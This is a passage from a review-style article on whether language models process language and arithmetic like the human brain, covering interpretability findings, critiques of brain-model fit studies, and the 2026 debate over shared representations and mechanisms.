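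Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their activations. The Llama and Gemma models got fewer than 30% of the problems right, so they may often have been close to guessing. But if the difference is real, training on a large amount of human text doesn't always produce the same method of arithmetic, human or otherwise.

### Solutions that resemble biology

Other studies have found mechanisms that look much more familiar. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a maximum length, such as 50 characters. The model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters they contain, so it must keep count of the characters itself.

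The researchers found ten features that track the position in the line. Each is active over a range of positions, for example from 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap. The features resemble place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. The ranges also get wider as the character count rises, much as people and animals represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. Other features respond to the distance from the end of the line, like boundary cells, which become active at a certain distance from a wall.

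These features lie along a curve that occupies only six dimensions of the activation. In one test, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the position on this curve with the position for a different character count could change whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also created something like an optical illusion. In software change logs, the characters "@@" can mark a point where a new count begins. Inserting them into ordinary prose diverted the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break, which disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mainly looked like code. The researchers call the parallel with human illusions suggestive but don't claim a direct analogy.

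Learning from human text is a poor explanation for the resemblance to place cells, since mice have place cells too. A more likely explanation is that both Claude and the brain need to represent position accurately with limited resources. In a simple mathematical model, Gurnee and colleagues found that packing many positions into a few dimensions produces the same kind of rippling curve. Claude's steps also differ from a person's. Someone writing a birthday card can see the edge of the card, while Claude combines estimates from many attention heads, starting from the number of tokens and their typical length.

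Lindsey and colleagues describe two cases that are closer to human thinking. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside these two steps. When writing a rhyming couplet, it activated features for "rabbit" before beginning the line that would end with that word. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined. In both cases, the model has an intermediate result that a person might also have, though it could get from one result to the next quite differently.

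### How far to trust these explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested many voxels without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of language models have a similar problem. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits and several other methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own example, a simple classifier could predict more accurately than guessing whether a film review was positive, using the activations of an untrained BERT.

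The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized network and reporting how much stronger the result is in the trained one. Brain studies use untrained models for the same purpose. But several incompatible explanations may fit the same behavior equally well, and this control can't distinguish between them. Large networks often contain more than one path to an answer, so switching off one path may change nothing, and finding one doesn't rule out others.

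The periodic patterns behind the dials show how a striking result can mislead. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in all the language models they examined, and in static embeddings such as GloVe. The same patterns appeared without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in a collection of text.

Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens. The pattern for 10 was stronger in the LSTM, but a linear classifier predicted a number's last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's vectors and fairly accurately from the transformer's. A periodic pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a usable dial. The patterns in the plain counts also suggest that the dials come partly from human habits, presumably our base-ten system and our preference for round numbers,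 even though people don't knowingly add by rotating anything.

The main results on addition hold up fairly well against these criticisms because the researchers predicted a new output and then produced it, rather than only finding a pattern. For example, they changed 1995 to 1998 and made a sum come out as a month. These experiments couldn't work on a network with random weights, because it can't add. The labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to individual neurons and Wen and colleagues' maps of the final layer are more vulnerable to the criticisms.

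A bigger limitation is that researchers have explained only a small part of any model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They chose which cases to publish, and their tools work better on some kinds of computation than others. We therefore can't infer how human-like the whole model is from the number of human-like mechanisms in their sample. The studies also mostly cover answers that a model gives without writing out its working, although a model can follow the school method line by line when it does write it out.

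### Comparing arithmetic with the brain evidence

The school method is a poor guide to how people add in their heads. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people have memorized the sums of one-digit numbers, as Claude has. Someone adding 36 and 59 might calculate 36 + 60 − 1, or might estimate the total and work out the last digit separately. The second method is close to Claude's two paths. If asked, that person might still describe carrying the 1. It also makes little sense to compare steps on paper with the activity of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits can be described as a set of dials. Nobody has traced a sum through a human brain neuron by neuron to see whether the brain contains anything similar. So a model's departure from the school method doesn't by itself show that it processes sums differently from people. The effect of token length on GPT-5's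 accuracy is better evidence of a difference, because people don't read numbers in fixed tokens.

Even if models add in a way entirely unlike people, this hardly conflicts with the brain recordings, because the brain's language network responds little or not at all to arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B, for example, is one of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix, and Cheng and colleagues found that its fit to brain responses improved as it trained. The differences in how models and brains represent who did what to whom are more relevant, because they concern sentence processing. To find out whether models and people do arithmetic in similar ways, researchers would have to record activity in the brain areas that people use for arithmetic while they are doing it.

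## What a good fit can establish about shared mechanism

Nobody can yet trace how a human brain processes a sentence or works out a sum. Claims that a language model shares a mechanism with the brain therefore rest on the inference that a model whose activations predict brain responses probably works as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined this kind of inference by rewriting claims from published papers as steps in formal logic. Many of their examples come from vision, but they argue that the inference is a problem for any theory that relies on it.

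### The direction of the inference

The reasoning they found in the literature has this form:

1. If a model correlates with human brain data, then the model does what humans do.
2. The model correlates with human brain data.
3. Therefore, the model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Guest and Martin object to the first premise, which they think no researcher would defend if asked directly. Researchers have much better reason to believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human brain data. But drawing the same conclusion from that premise would be affirming the consequent, a fallacy like concluding that an animal is a whale because it lives in water, as whales do.

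A good fit doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look the same from outside, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Each clock's reading perfectly predicts the other's, but someone who studied the clockwork would be wrong to conclude that the microchip clock also needs winding.

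Researchers also don't apply the first premise consistently. If a good fit guaranteed that a model does what humans do, a model that does something else could not fit well. Image-recognition networks sometimes label a photo of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for people to notice. Researchers conclude that such a network needs a different design or training, but they don't deny that it correlates with human data on ordinary photos. A language model that adds numbers by methods that schools don't teach can also still predict how people's brains respond to stories.

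This criticism affects some claims more than others. Antonello and colleagues claim that accurate prediction requires similar representations, which is close to the first premise, but their claim doesn't cover the steps of a computation. Guest and Martin are less worried by papers that say a model "may" resemble the brain, but they warn that readers can still take away the stronger claim.

### Support that comes in degrees

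One objection is that scientists seldom deduce theories from data and instead ask which explanation the data make more probable. Guest and Martin accept part of this objection. They don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and they note that inference to the best explanation, a normal part of science, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent.

How much a good fit supports a shared algorithm depends on how probable the fit would be without one. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two possibilities: the model and the brain share an algorithm, or they share only some features of language. Before seeing any data, a researcher gives the shared algorithm a probability of 20%. A good fit has a probability of 0.95 if there is a shared algorithm and 0.80 if there are only shared features. By Bayes' rule, the probability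 of a shared algorithm after a good fit is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 0.23

The good fit raised the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to about 23%. A poor fit would have been more informative, lowering it to about 6%.

Repeating the experiment with new stories provides limited evidence of a shared algorithm. Five good fits would raise its probability from 20% to about 37% if each were independent evidence. The increase would be smaller in practice because, if shared features produced the first good fit, they will very likely produce the next four as well. A test is more useful when the two explanations lead to different predictions. If a result had a probability of 0.95 with a shared algorithm and only 0.20 with shared features, observing it once would raise the researcher's estimate from 20% to 54%.

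The argument depends mainly on the second probability, the chance of a good fit without a shared algorithm. Guest and Martin say that probabilistic reasoning is subject to the same constraints as deduction, because its premises also have to be true of the world. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Norton, we can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from a single sample, but we can't do this for wax, because its composition varies. The two generalizations have the same form, and only facts about the materials show which is sound. Likewise, researchers can't learn from Bayes' rule how well a system with a different algorithm would fit the brain, so they have to test such systems.

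If Antonello and Huth are right that good predictors discover generally useful features of language, many such systems should fit fairly well. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) provides more direct evidence from seven people who listened to *Moth Radio Hour* stories. It compared a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B with a description of the stories' meaning based on interpretable concrete and abstract properties. A substantial part of the information that predicted brain responses was common to both, though each also predicted something the other did not.

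A list of semantic properties has no attention heads and doesn't predict the next word, so the part of LLaMA's fit that it shares with the list doesn't depend on how LLaMA computes. This overlap may be somewhat inflated because two of the systems that rated the properties were Llama models, though the researchers checked the ratings against human judgments.

### Differences that a linear fit can't detect

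Some differences between systems would remain hidden even if the fit were perfect. Suppose that one system stores two numbers, s and t, while another stores their sum and difference, s + t and s − t. Any weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second:

a·s + b·t = ((a + b)/2)·(s + t) + ((a − b)/2)·(s − t)

If a regression can predict a voxel from s and t, another can make the same predictions from their sum and difference. Ridge regression therefore can't tell a system that stores s and t from one that stores their sum and difference. For the same predictions, the squared weights on the sum and difference add up to half as much as those on s and t, so doubling λ for the sum and difference makes the two regressions' predictions identical. RSA based on straight-line distances can't separate the systems either, because storing the sum and difference multiplies every distance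 by √2 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The two systems may nevertheless do different things next. Suppose that both have to calculate s × t. The system that stores s and t can multiply them directly. The system that stores the sum and difference can square both numbers, subtract one square from the other and divide by four:

((s + t)² − (s − t)²) / 4 = s × t

If s is 6 and t is 4, the first system calculates 6 × 4 = 24, and the second calculates (100 − 4)/4 = 24. A researcher who recorded only the stored numbers and the answer could not tell from a linear fit which method a system had used. Recording the intermediate step would help, because only the second system computes 100 and 4. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly found the dials for two numbers and for their sum, but not the step between. An fMRI scan that images the brain every two seconds is far too slow to show such a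 step.

Linear fits can detect many other differences. If a system discarded t, for example, no regression on its activations could recover t. A measure that depends on the individual numbers in an activation can also distinguish s and t from their sum and difference.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) used a measure that is sensitive to rotation. It gradually rotated models' activations, which mixes the individual numbers together but preserves all the information available to a linear regression. On average, random rotation lowered the match with fMRI responses in the language network, though the original axes did not match as well as the best possible choice of axes.

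The individual numbers in an activation are somewhat related to brain responses, which an ordinary encoding model ignores. This doesn't show that a unit in the model behaves like a neuron, because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. The recordings also used the passages from the 2021 benchmark, where sentence length and position explain much of the fit, so the matching axes may carry some of that information.

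### Testing the method on known models

In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the best-fitting model is the right one in a case where they knew the answer. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. First they fitted a linear transformation of each model's representations to the human judgments. Then they used one model at a time to generate artificial judgments that were about as variable as people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to the artificial judgments and checked whether the one that generated them predicted them best.

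More data made the test more accurate, but even with millions of artificial judgments, accuracy leveled off below 80%, compared with 5% for guessing. In each error, a wrong model predicted the data better than the model that had produced it. Avitan and Golan trace these errors mainly to the linear transformation, which changes how similar a model's representations of different objects are.

The 80% figure is for vision models and behavior, so it can't be applied to language models and brain recordings. But the test was easier than the real problem in one respect, because the right model was always among the 20 candidates. Researchers who compare language models with the brain can't be sure that the right model is among their candidates, so even the best one may be a poor description of what the brain does.

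In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test, also for vision. Using fMRI recordings of people watching short videos, they first ranked a wide range of vision models in the usual way, by comparing a model's layers with one brain region at a time. This method rated many quite different models as equivalent. They then measured how each region's responses relate to those of every other visual region. If region A responds much like region B but unlike region C, a model layer that matches A should also resemble B more than C.

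These patterns of relationships were very stable across people, but even the top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had tied on the usual score differed sharply on the new one. The test is useful because a model that shares only some features with the brain is less likely to pass. Passing would still not prove that the algorithm is the same, since two systems could have the same relationships between stages but get from one stage to the next in different ways.

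Jia applied a similar test to language, but it was inconclusive for the podcast data, where even another person's recordings failed the test. The vision results show that a relational test can reveal differences between models, but researchers need more reliable recordings to use one for language.

Höfling and colleagues also distinguish a model that serves as a tool from one that explains how the brain computes. A model that predicts well can be a useful tool whatever its mechanism. This distinction matters more now that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, among others, have released or begun building large networks trained directly on brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it.

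### The 2026 exchange over shared principles

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that the similarity between language models and the brain is not a coincidence. They point out that decades of work on explicit grammatical rules never produced a program that could handle everyday language, whereas language models handle it without built-in grammar. They attribute the models' success to two principles.

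One possible shared mechanism is the population code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a word in its context, and no single unit stands for a concept or rule. The other is statistical learning from context, in which a model learns whatever patterns help it predict text. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" but not "he drove her sad", and a model learns this habit the same way it learns to match plural verbs with plural subjects.

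Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain, like a language model, uses population codes and learns from statistical patterns. Neuroscientists find population codes in systems for vision and movement, and single neurons in language areas respond to context-dependent mixtures of linguistic features. Infants are also highly sensitive to statistical patterns in what they hear. If brains and language models face the same learning problem and use the same kind of code, it would be natural for them to reach similar representations.

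Some of the evidence comes from electrodes that recorded patients' brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. The internal vectors of the speech recognition model Whisper predicted this activity far better than phonemes and parts of speech did. Researchers could partly recover phonemes and parts of speech from the vectors, although nobody had built those categories into the model. This shows that such categories can emerge from learning. The vectors' better predictions are weaker evidence that the brain doesn't use these categories, because the vectors also carry information about sound and context that the labels leave out.

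The most specific case for a shared mechanism concerns prediction. In an intracranial study by Goldstein and colleagues, a word's embedding began to predict brain activity well before the person heard the word, as we would expect if listeners anticipate what comes next. But neighboring words are related, so the embedding of "birthday" might predict the brain's response to a preceding "happy" even if the listener anticipated nothing. The effect persisted when researchers used static embeddings, removed highly predictable word pairs and controlled for the preceding words' embeddings.

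Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how far the effect can be separated from such dependencies in the speech. A regression fitted to brain activity before a word also doesn't generalize to activity after it, so the brain isn't simply producing its normal response early. They suggest that the brain holds a range of expectations about likely words until one arrives. That is possible, but the regression would also fail to generalize if the earlier activity were only a response to the preceding words.

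Kumar, Sumers and colleagues compared brain responses with the information that individual attention heads in BERT add to an activation. This comes closer to comparing processing steps than an ordinary encoding model does. The heads' contributions predicted responses to stories much better than grammatical relations between words did. How far back in the text each head attended also corresponded to differences within the language network. However, Toneva and Wehbe's experiment with averaged attention suggests that such a fit doesn't necessarily mean the brain selects words as BERT does.

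Nastase and colleagues say that a linear encoding model can't by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They also list large differences between language models and people. A person would need thousands of years to read the training text of a recent GPT model, and a transformer keeps an exact record of thousands of earlier tokens, while a listener has to condense what was said almost at once. Their main claim is that language models and the brain have converged on a similar format for representing language. In *Open reviews*, Nastase agrees that prediction scores alone can't easily show how particular qualities of a language model relate to brain activity.

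Murphy replied in 2026 that alignment underdetermines mechanism, meaning that many different mechanisms are compatible with the same alignment. This claim is well supported. Linear fits can't distinguish certain codes even in principle, and Avitan and Golan found that the best-fitting model was often the wrong one, even when the right one was available. Paris and Finn also warn that prediction alone can't distinguish properties that vary together in natural stories.

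*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers don't know the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to say what a matching mechanism in a model would look like. Even the anatomical definitions of Broca's and Wernicke's areas remain unsettled. The paper concludes that researchers currently have no criterion for distinguishing a real correspondence between mechanisms from a superficial correlation.

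*Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) argues that any system that processes language correctly must perform some symbolic operations, such as keeping track of which item fills which role. If both brains and language models do this, there must be more than one way to do it. The paper proposes a brain model in which the network's wiring performs these operations without having learned them. It argues that language models are unlikely to explain how the brain performs them, partly because a transformer can process its whole input at once.

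*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) challenges the contrast between vectors and symbols. It reports that many kinds of network, including language models, contain tensor product representations, which combine the vector for each item with a vector for its role and add up the results. A population code can therefore hold something much like a symbolic structure. The paper suggests that the brain may use such representations too, since they describe language models well and language models fit brain responses well.

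That last step is weak, because two variables that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Suppose an encoding model's prediction correlates at 0.20 with a voxel's response and at 0.95 with a symbolic approximation of the prediction. The correlation between the approximation and the voxel's response could then be anything from about −0.12 to 0.50. The paper makes no strong claim about the brain and calls for tests on brain recordings.

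Nastase and colleagues have already conceded Murphy's point about what an encoding model proves, so the remaining disagreement is about how much their claim of a shared format explains. Population codes also appear in visual cortex and image-recognition networks, so we learn little about language in particular from finding them in both language models and language areas. Guest and Martin make a similar objection to the statement that brains and networks both apply nonlinear transformations to their inputs. That statement is true but too general to explain anything.

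The claim that models and brains also arrange sentences in similar ways is more informative, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Fodor and colleagues' experiment with role-swapped sentences, transformers matched brain responses worse than a model with explicit roles did. Nastase and colleagues' strongest argument is that language models acquire grammar from text through a general learning method, so we can no longer assume that the brain must have grammatical rules built in. This argument doesn't depend on brain recordings. It removes one reason to believe in built-in rules but doesn't show what the brain does instead.

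Interventions, such as Tuckute and colleagues' use of chosen sentences to drive or suppress the language network, can narrow the possibilities further. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes that researchers treat language models as biologists treat laboratory animals, altering them to learn about another system. Merlin and Toneva did this when they reduced models' fit to the brain and tested what else the models had lost. Such experiments can show which information a model needs for a task, but researchers would have to test separately whether the brain needs it too.

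### Convergence on one representation of the world

The Platonic representation hypothesis offers a different explanation for the fit, one that involves nothing specifically human. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. Mineault's explanation, in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), is that a dense enough sample of reality is compatible with only one arrangement, while networks trained on small or unrepresentative samples each make different errors.

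A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text might both represent dogs as more similar to wolves than to teapots, because dogs and wolves look alike and people write similar things about them. Mineault cites work that matched the representations of text and image networks without using any pictures paired with their descriptions. The human brain learns about the same world, so it could also end up with similar representations.

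If the hypothesis were true, any sufficiently capable network would fit the brain well, whatever its algorithm. In the invented illustration, a good fit would then have a probability of 0.95 whether or not the algorithm was shared, so observing one would not change the researcher's 20% estimate. The hypothesis is about representations, so even perfect convergence would not show how each system computes them.

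Mineault regards convergence as the default but lists evidence that vision networks and brains also diverge. Networks explain only about half of the variance in neurons' responses in high-level visual cortex, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that networks above roughly 70% accuracy at recognizing images explain less of these responses. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on more data keeps improving the match with human behavior, but the match with neurons levels off. If capable networks were converging on the brain's representations, the match with neurons should keep improving too.

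Another objection comes from running the regression backward. Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict the units of vision networks from brain activity than to predict brain activity from the networks. They conclude that the networks represent dimensions that the brain doesn't. Recording only a small sample of neurons could also make the backward prediction harder, but it wouldn't explain why networks trained to resist misleading changes to images were easier to predict from the brain.

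These findings seem to conflict with a study by Chen and Bonner, who found that brains and various vision networks share a small set of dimensions. Mineault suggests that both can be right. Chen and Bonner's method mainly detects the dimensions along which activations vary most, so a network could share those with the brain and still have many others of its own.

The hypothesis that the world itself forces every learner toward the same representation is harder to test in language, because the people who wrote the text chose what to mention and which distinctions to put into words. A language model could therefore become similar to the brain by learning how people describe the world, even if the hypothesis is false.

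The available evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Parra concludes that the neural correlates of language models are "specific to human language", which is difficult to reconcile with a version of the hypothesis in which any rich source of data would lead to convergence. Guo and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA and Baichuan also shows that the training text matters, although a defender of the hypothesis could reply that LLaMA had seen too little Chinese to converge. A weaker version, in which capable networks and brains share some broad distinctions but differ in many details, is compatible with all these results and would be enough to produce a moderately good fit without a shared algorithm.
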